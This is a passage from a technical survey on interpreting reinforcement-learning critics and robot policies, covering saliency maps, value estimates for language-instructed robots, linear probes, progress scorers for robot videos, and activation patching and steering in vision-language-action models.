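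DDPG trains its actor using the slope of Q with respect to the action, so a critic whose values look accurate can still push the actor in the wrong direction. Adding a ripple of 0.01 sin(1000a) to Q changes no value by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 10. A state-value map of this critic would look nearly perfect, yet the agent could learn to push a joint the wrong way. An error this small in a PPO agent's baseline would have little effect.

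A saliency map of a critic that takes an action as input can either hold the action fixed as the observation changes or let the actor respond. If the action is fixed, the map explains the value of that action. If the actor responds, the map explains the value of the state under the policy. The two maps agree to first order when the critic's slope with respect to the action is zero.

*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic's gradients to improve training. The agents learn skills from recorded camera images before anyone specifies a reward. In each round, the method calculates the gradient of Q with respect to the pixels, keeps the pixels with the largest gradients and masks the others. The image encoder then has to predict what happens next from both the masked and the full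 image. The actor learns from the critic, much as in DDPG.

In one walking-robot task, the new image processing made the agent's value estimates track actual returns more closely than those of an earlier method, and the agent earned more reward. This suggests that the gradients pick out useful pixels. It does not show that the maps explain the agent's behaviour, because the method also adds prediction tasks, which could help without any masks. The method is also somewhat circular, since a critic that responds to the wrong pixels will produce a mask that keeps them. Training on the full image alongside the masked one should limit this.

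### Eyes or muscle memory

Beylier and colleagues, who compared the four algorithms on Atari games, also studied PPO agents that control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The agents receive a camera image and proprioception (readings from the body, such as joint angles and forces). The researchers measured each source's share of the saliency and tracked it during training.

In one task, the arm uses a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. At first, most of the reward came from moving the hand towards the joystick, and proprioception's share rose. Later, when the reward depended on the car's position, vision became dominant. In the other task, a display shows a colour and the arm has to press the matching one of four buttons. Vision gradually became more important in this task too, but proprioception kept the larger share.

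The researchers suspected that the second agent had memorised where the buttons were, so that it needed to see the display but could find the buttons by sensing the position of its arm. To test this, they trained other agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. In those agents, the buttons received a clearly larger share of the saliency (p = 0.009), and plain gradients showed the same increase.

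The result fits the explanation, but the two groups also differed in performance. Agents with fixed buttons scored 76.4 on average and those with moving buttons −4.5, so the comparison is between agents that mastered their task and agents that mostly failed. Moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones would be a more direct test. If they reached for the old positions, memorisation would be the likely cause. As in the Atari experiments, Beylier and colleagues traced the saliency from a layer that the actor and critic share, so the saliency shares do not describe the actor alone.

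### Tracing influence through time

A saliency map of one observation cannot show how an earlier event led to the agent's current action by changing the environment. If an agent switches on a lamp and later reacts to the light, the earlier action influences the later one through the lamp, not through the network. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about a CoinRun agent, proposes tracing such influence with a learned simulator.

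The simulator is a neural network trained to imitate the game. Unlike the game, it lets gradients through, so a backward pass can run from an action to the earlier game situation, then to the agent's earlier action, and so on. In the draft's example, the agent jumps over a buzzsaw at step 20, and the map shows the buzzsaw contributing just before the jump. The draft reports that changing the agent's hidden activity to represent a buzzsaw as a box, which is safe to land on, makes the agent jump onto buzzsaws much more often, but it gives no figures.

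The method has clear limits even in this game. The simulator needed plain black backgrounds and made mistakes, such as continuing the game after the agent reached the coin. It also followed only the agent's most likely action at each step, so it shows little of the agent's less common behaviour.

Chaotic motion would cause a deeper problem. The gradient over t steps is a product of t one-step gradients:

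$$\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_0} = \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_{t-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial s_2}{\partial s_1}\,\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial s_0}$$

Its size grows at the rate at which nearby runs separate. In Walker Walk, where the measured rate is 0.16 per step, it grows about 25-fold in 20 steps and about ten-million-fold in 100. A map of influence over 100 steps would therefore make the earliest moments look overwhelmingly important, whatever happened in them. The map would be correct for changes of less than a ten-millionth, but it would not show the effect of a larger change, such as moving an obstacle by a centimetre.

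Errors in the simulator grow in the same way. An error of 0.001 grows to about 1 after 43 steps, and by then the simulated robot may be behaving quite differently from the real one. The errors grow less over short windows. For longer windows, it is safer to make a change of realistic size at the earlier moment, run the actual environment many times with a little noise, and compare how often the later behaviour occurs with and without the change.

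## Robots and agents that follow language instructions

Unlike a simulated walker, which always has the same task, a robot that follows written instructions gets a new task with each instruction. The same scene can be close to success under one instruction and far from it under another, and how close it is also depends on what the robot has already done. Many of these robots use a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions.

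### One picture with several values

Suppose a kitchen camera shows a pot of soup on the stove, with its lid and a salt shaker beside it. The reward is 1 when the robot completes its instruction, the discount factor is 0.99, and the robot never fails. It needs 21 steps to put the lid on, and 40 steps to salt the soup and put the shaker back.

| Instruction | Done so far | Steps left | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
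| Put the lid on the pot | Nothing | 21 | 0.82 |
| Salt the soup, then put the lid on | Nothing | 61 | 0.55 |
| Salt the soup, then put the lid on | Soup salted, shaker back in place | 21 | 0.82 |

The picture is the same in all three rows, because dissolved salt is invisible. The value therefore needs two more arguments, the instruction ℓ and the history h, which contains all observations and actions so far:

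$$V^{\pi}(h, \ell) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid h_t = h,\ \ell]$$

The full state includes the salt in the soup, so someone who knew the full state would not need the history. The camera shows only part of the state, and the history supplies some of what is missing. A value network that receives only the current image and the instruction must predict the same value for the second and third rows. If its training data contain both situations equally often, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.68, which is wrong for both. A policy with the same two inputs could not tell whether to reach for the salt or the lid, so the robot in the table must have some form of memory.

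A state-value map of this kitchen, coloured by the position of the robot's hand, would need a separate version for each instruction and often for each stage of the task. Measuring the values by rollouts is also much harder than in a grid world. The only reward usually comes at the end, when a person judges whether the robot succeeded, and no simulator reproduces a real kitchen well enough to restart it from any chosen moment. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) allowed their robot 200 seconds to make a double espresso. At that length, estimating a single point on the map from a hundred attempts could take more than five and a half hours, plus the time someone would need to put the cup, the coffee and the machine back as they were.

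### SayCan and VoxPoser

Two early systems produced values for language instructions, though neither took them from a policy that turns instructions directly into motion. SayCan (2022), a Google system, had a fixed list of short skills. A language model scored how useful each skill would be as the next step of the instruction, and a learned value function scored how likely the robot was to succeed at it from its current state. The robot then carried out the skill with the highest product of the two scores. If "pick up the sponge" scores 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for success because no sponge is in reach, and "go to the counter" scores 0.3 and 0.9, the products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the counter. The success score is a state value, but for one short skill rather than the whole instruction.

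VoxPoser (2023) produces something more like a state-value map. A language model writes code that fills a 3D grid of the space around the robot with scores, which are high where the hand should go and low near things it should avoid. A motion planner then looks for a path that follows the high scores. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) groups both systems with early attempts to make robots transparent through modular design.

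VoxPoser's grid is an input to the planner, whereas a state-value map of a trained policy measures what that policy achieves. If the arm is too short to reach a shelf, VoxPoser's grid can still give the shelf the highest score, but the value of an instruction to put a cup there is zero under any policy for that arm.

### Scoring progress from video

Vision-language models, which take images and text and output text, can produce a value-like number without any training on robots. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced Generative Value Learning, in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro receives 30 frames of a robot video with a description of the task and outputs a completion percentage for each frame. The target is the fraction of an expert's demonstration that has elapsed, t/T, so a frame halfway through has a target of 50%.

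When the frames were in order, the model produced steadily rising numbers whatever the video showed. Ma and colleagues therefore shuffled every frame except the first, which they left in place because many videos look equally plausible in reverse. They scored the predictions by the rank correlation between the predicted percentages and the true order of the frames. This correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

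The hardest test used 250 household tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress, with two demonstrations of each. The correlation was positive for just over 60% of the videos, and the median correlation was only 0.12. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised these figures to 90% and 0.37. Predicting each frame separately did not work. On one set of simpler videos, its average correlation was −0.08, compared with 0.74 for the full method.

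Ma and colleagues also used the correlation to judge the videos themselves, but a low score can come from a clumsy robot, a badly placed camera or a weak model. One large collection, DROID, averaged −0.01, and many of the low-scoring videos they inspected had poor camera angles or hid the objects behind the arm. The same problem appeared when they used the percentages to weight training examples for seven real tasks. Four tasks improved, one stayed the same and two got worse. Those two had correlations of 0.09 and 0.19, and in both the overhead camera did not show the task's progress clearly.

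Progress also differs from state value because it doesn't depend on the policy. Two robots holding the same cup over the same sink have made equal progress, even if one drops half the cups it carries.

Later methods get the score from the model in a different way. *TOPReward* (2026) observes that Generative Value Learning worked far better with Gemini than with openly available models. It attributes part of the gap to requiring the model to write well-formatted numbers, and instead measures progress by the probability the model gives to a word stating that the task is complete. Other methods train on labelled robot videos, often with elapsed time as the label. *Yuheng* (2026) points out that such labels, taken from expert demonstrations, make a model too optimistic about runs that stall or go backwards.

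*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how serious this is. The team collected 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks, and annotators marked each moment when part of a task was achieved or undone. The team then tested 27 scorers, checking whether each one's score rose when part of a task was achieved and fell when it was undone. The table shows four of the scorers and a control that ignores the video and reports only elapsed time. RoboReward is a model trained to grade robot videos from 1 to 5.

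| Scorer | Correlation with time in successful runs | Share of real falls detected | Share of reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0% | None reported |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.81 | 4% | 21% |
| Generative Value Learning with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.79 | 42% | 17% |
| TOPReward | 0.38 | 50% | 11% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the frames in order | 0.90 | 24% | 74% |

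The control gets a perfect correlation without using any pixels, so a high correlation on successful videos is weak evidence that a score follows the task. About one change in ten was a fall, so random reports of a fall would be right about 10% of the time, and TOPReward did hardly better. GPT-6.1 Sol was usually right when it reported a fall but missed three quarters of all falls.

General-purpose models detected dropped objects much better than objects placed in the wrong location. A drop is a setback under any instruction, but the value of a placement depends on the instruction, so a model that doesn't check the destination can mistake a cup in the wrong cupboard for progress.

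No scorer could indicate that the camera was missing the decisive part of the scene. Final scores were more useful. With them, GPT-6.1 Sol and two other models picked the most complete of several attempts at a task at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice. A progress curve from such a model is therefore better for sorting finished runs than for finding when a run went wrong.

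### The value model of π\*0.6

π\*0.6, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, has a value model that learned from the outcomes of robot runs. It is a separate network, smaller than the policy, which takes the camera images and the instruction. Amin and colleagues gave a reward of −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end and a large penalty for failure. Apart from the penalty, the value is then minus the number of steps left until success. They scaled it for each task so that it lies between −1 and 0.

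The network outputs a probability for each of 201 value ranges, and the average of this distribution is the value estimate. States with different prospects can have the same average. Suppose the longest episode has 1,000 steps and failure counts as −1. A state that is certain to lead to success after 600 more steps then has a value of −0.6, and so does a state from which half the runs succeed after 200 more steps and half fail. A plot of the average would show the same height for both states, but the full distribution would have one peak for the first and two for the second.

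Amin and colleagues plot the estimate over whole episodes, with falls in red and rises in green, and place camera frames above the curve. The examples include a successful attempt at folding laundry and a failed manipulation task. They report that the curve correctly shows the robot's mistakes and how fast it progresses. The plots support this for the episodes shown, but the paper gives no error rate for the value model comparable to the tests of Liang and colleagues.

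The curve also reflects a mixture of policies, because the value model learns from human demonstrations, attempts by earlier versions of the robot, and attempts in which a person stepped in. If the final policy is faster than these, its true values are higher than the plotted ones. The model also receives only the current observation. Amin and colleagues treat this as the full state for simplicity, although that is not true in general. In the salted soup example, such a model would have the averaging problem described above.

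π\*0.6 does not learn by policy gradients. Its value model labels each recorded action as better or worse than a threshold, and the policy learns to imitate all the actions with the label as an extra piece of text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". In use, the robot receives the positive label. Amin and colleagues chose this method partly because policy gradients need the probability of an action, which their policy does not readily provide. They also tried a version of PPO on the same laundry data, and it completed far fewer tasks per hour.

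### Values inside a robot's policy network

Many vision-language-action models learn only by imitating demonstrations and have no value model. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the internal activity of several such models, using data from 1,400 simulated runs. At each step, the target was γ raised to the number of steps remaining if the run succeeded, and zero if it failed.

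The table shows the share of variance that the best probe of each kind explained.

| Source of the features | New runs of familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, a robot policy | 74% | 55% |
| OpenVLA, a robot policy | 76% | 55% |
| DINOv2, a general image network | 69% | 51% |
| Random projection | 56% | 39% |
| Joint readings | 20% | 11% |
| Elapsed share of the run | 3% | 3% |

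When Zhang, Nie and colleagues compared two moments from the same task and time step, the π0.5 probe ranked them correctly about 92% of the time, so the probes were not just detecting the task or the time. But DINOv2, which was not trained to control robots, did nearly as well as the robot policies. Most of the signal is therefore available to any good image network, and the result is weak evidence that imitation training itself creates an estimate of value.

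They also used the probe to choose actions. At each decision, the robot's policy proposed 16 motions, a simulator ran the first five actions of each, and the probe scored the resulting scene. On a plate-pushing task, success rose from 26.7% to 44.3%. The probe accounts for only part of the gain, because the selection rule preferred motions that completed the task in the simulator and otherwise added the simulator's reward to the probe's score. The method also requires restarting the scene 16 times per decision. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) proposes using linear probes on π0.5 to monitor progress while the robot works, which requires no restarts.

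As with game-playing agents, a policy may not use information that a probe can decode. For example, probes in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) decoded how the instruction related to the scene with over 99% success, and the study located the fault in the later part of the network, which produces actions.

### Agents that act through text

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the state is the text so far, so one can restart from any point by feeding the model the same text again. This makes rollouts practical, which they are not for a robot. *VinePPO* used rollouts to test PPO's critics, comparing their ranking of possible next steps with the results of many sampled completions. The critics' accuracy was near chance, so the method drops the critic and uses the completions for training.

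*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) sets out the calculation. For a question x and an answer made of steps y₁, y₂ and so on, the advantage of step i is

$$\hat A_i = \hat V(x, y_1, \dots, y_i) - \hat V(x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

where each estimate is the average reward of K completions sampled from that point. If two of eight completions are right before a step and six of eight are right after it, the step has an advantage of +0.5. With so few samples, this difference has a standard error of about 0.22. The estimates have no systematic bias, though, and together they form a value curve along the answer, much like the π\*0.6 plots. On several sets of mathematics problems, VinePPO trained better models than ordinary PPO did.

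The computation required grows with the number of steps. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces it by having a language model compare several runs and pick one segment that may have decided the outcome. The method then samples completions only from the start and end of that segment.

Restarting becomes harder once the agent acts on something outside the text. After an agent has ordered shoes, for example, feeding it the earlier text does not cancel the order. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) presents GiGPO, which needs neither restarts nor a critic. Like GRPO, GiGPO runs the same task several times, but it also looks for states that occur more than once in these runs. The paper reports tests on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

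*STAPO* (2026) gives a formal definition of such a group. For a repeated state s̃, it contains every action taken there and the return that followed:

$$\mathcal{G}(\tilde s) = \{(a_t^{(i)}, R_t^{(i)}) \mid s_t^{(i)} = \tilde s\}$$

Suppose an agent passes a closed fridge in five runs. In three of them it opens the fridge and gets returns of 1, 1 and 0, and in the other two it walks away and gets 0. The group's average return is 0.4. Relative to this baseline, the average advantage is about +0.27 for opening the fridge and −0.4 for walking away, so training favours opening it.

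The group's average return also estimates the state's value, and computing it requires no rollouts beyond those used for training. Colouring each repeated state by its average would give a partial state-value map. Estimates for states that occur only once would be unreliable because each is based on a single return, and these states also provide no comparison for training. According to the GiGPO paper, the grouping adds less than 0.002% to the training time.

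Averaging over visits to "the same state" can mislead when the state is described too coarsely. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes an ALFWorld run in which the agent visits the same countertop twice with empty hands. It had already found and moved the target object before one of the visits but not the other. A coarse description puts both visits in one group, although much less of the task remains after the object has been moved, so the group's average fits neither visit. A related method called HGPO addresses this by forming groups using histories of several lengths. Longer histories make the visits within each group more alike, but they also make the groups smaller and their averages noisier.

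### What a saliency map has to explain

Saliency maps are easier to compute for a real robot than state-value maps because they do not need restarts. But a vision-language-action model takes in image patches, words and joint angles, which have no common unit and cannot all be removed in the same way. For example, one can blur a patch, but not a word. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) deletes words or replaces them with their opposites. These two changes test different things, because deleting "left" from "turn left" leaves the instruction vague, while changing it to "right" gives the robot a clear but different instruction.

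Some models divide each movement into small ranges, with one token per range, and output a probability for every possible token. A saliency map can then explain the log-probability of the chosen token, as it does for a game-playing agent. Other models use diffusion or flow matching to produce a whole sequence of movements, refining random numbers over several passes into a smooth motion. As Amin and colleagues note, this procedure gives no readily computed probability for the final motion, so the log-probability that a saliency map would usually explain is not readily available.

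π\*0.6 illustrates how easy it would be to explain the wrong output. During training it predicts the motion both as tokens and by flow matching, independently of each other. The tokens have probabilities, but a saliency map of them would explain a prediction that the robot's arms do not carry out.

A simple substitute is to measure how far the motion moves when part of the input changes. The unaltered and altered runs must start from the same random numbers, since otherwise some of the difference would come from the noise. Zhang, Xu and colleagues base their saliency method on this idea and apply it to π0.5. They blur a random selection of patches 100 times and record the squared change in the action, δ_k, for each selection k. The score of patch i is

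$$S_i = \frac{1}{Nq}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \delta_k\, b_{ik}$$

where N is the number of selections, q is the probability of blurring a patch, and b_{ik} is 1 if selection k blurs patch i and 0 otherwise. It is roughly the average change in the action when that patch is among the blurred ones. One map took 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for choosing an action, so it suits analysis after the fact.

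The method can mislead when several motions are equally good. If a robot can pass a bottle on either side, blurring an unimportant patch might make the robot switch from left to right, which is a large change in motion even though it would succeed either way. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their score assumes a single preferred motion.

Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, use gradients instead. Their test model, Evo-1, refines 50 future actions in 32 passes and carries out the first 15 before taking a new picture. They define one number for the whole process,

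$$\phi = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert f_\theta(Z_t, C, t) \rVert^2$$

where Z_t is the unfinished motion at pass t, C is the encoded input and f is the output of the motion network. The method combines the gradients of φ with the network's attention weights to score the patches and words, and scores the joint readings separately. But φ measures only the size of the outputs, so it has the same blind spot as the length-based score for camera-controlled robots: it misses patches that change an output's direction but not its length.

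The patch scores and the word scores are scaled separately, so that each set adds up to 1. In one run with the instruction "Rotate the faucet clockwise", the brightest word was "faucet" at first and "clockwise" later. These scores show which words mattered most relative to other words, but not whether the robot relied more on the instruction or on the camera.

### Testing the maps by masking

Agrawal and colleagues tested their maps by removing image patches and letting the simulated robot act on what remained. They ranked the patches again for each new image. If a map is right, masking its brightest patches should make the robot fail, and keeping only those patches should let it succeed. They compared their maps with random patches and with an average of raw attention weights from the early layers. The table shows success rates on two sets of simulated tasks, Meta-World and LIBERO.

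| Test | Random patches | Attention, early layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, 10% masked | 65.8% | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| Meta-World, only 30% kept | 12.6% | 22.8% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO, 10% masked | 84.5% | 41.5% | 59.5% |
| LIBERO, 30% masked | 80.5% | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| LIBERO, only 30% kept | 4.8% | 56.0% | 37.0% |

Both methods found patches that the policy needs. GRAF-VLA did clearly better on Meta-World, while plain attention did better on LIBERO when the test masked or kept few patches. The researchers had tuned GRAF-VLA's settings on both benchmarks, with different random seeds, but left the attention method at its published settings. The early attention weights were a useful guide to influence on the output in this model, although attention weights do not measure that influence.

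The methods ranked differently in a second test, in which Agrawal and colleagues measured how far masking moved the planned motion at each decision, without letting the robot carry out the altered plan. On Meta-World, masking 20% of the patches moved the plan by an average of 15.1 units with the attention ranking and 14.8 with GRAF-VLA. Masking by attention therefore changed the plans slightly more, though it caused fewer failures when the robot acted. The distance moved does not distinguish a harmless detour from a missed grasp, which is a reason to prefer the test in which the robot acts.

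Some of the bright patches were in empty corners of the image. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the known tendency of such image networks to store information about the whole scene in patches with little content of their own. If they are right, the map correctly shows that the network uses those positions, but not because the corner of the table itself is important.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues asked whether a saliency map can predict failure. They calculated the share of the most influential patches that lay in parts of the scene irrelevant to the task, such as the wall or stray objects. Across 41 simulated tasks with five random seeds each, this share correlated with the success rate at −0.77. The relationship is strong, but they tried five cut-offs for "most influential" and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. The tasks also ranged from familiar to entirely new, and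 an unfamiliar task could both lower the success rate and scatter the saliency, even if the background didn't cause the failures. Replacing the background during a run and recording whether the robot then fails would test whether the background is the cause.

The problem of history recurs in robots that follow navigation instructions. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) found that attribution maps stayed very similar as a robot moved from one stage of an instruction to the next, even though the relevant landmark had changed. It therefore links each past observation to a stage of the instruction before making the map. *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (2026) proposes a numerical check that calculates how often the saliency falls on the named landmark when the robot's action is acceptable and subtracts how often it does so when the action is wrong. If the two rates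 were 60% and 55%, saliency on the landmark would be almost no help in predicting whether the robot was about to act correctly.

### Changing the activity inside the model

Researchers can also intervene on the network's internal activity. In activation patching, they run the model with one instruction, insert activity recorded under another, and measure how much the action changes. Testing every location this way is slow, so attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. These estimates form a kind of saliency map for the inside of the network, and activation patching can check them directly.

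*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) made this check on two robot models. The estimates closely matched the measured effects for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, especially in the early layers. Because the method's reliability can differ between models, a researcher has to repeat the check for each new one.

Steering uses what is read from a model's internal activity to control the robot. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) matched parts of this activity with words from the model's vocabulary and found directions related to concepts such as speed. Changing the activity along these directions altered the robot's behaviour while it was running, without further training. This confirms that the directions influence the robot's actions, but not that the robot normally slows down for the reason the word suggests. Changing the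 activity along a direction can affect the motion even if ordinary scenes and instructions rarely produce that activity.
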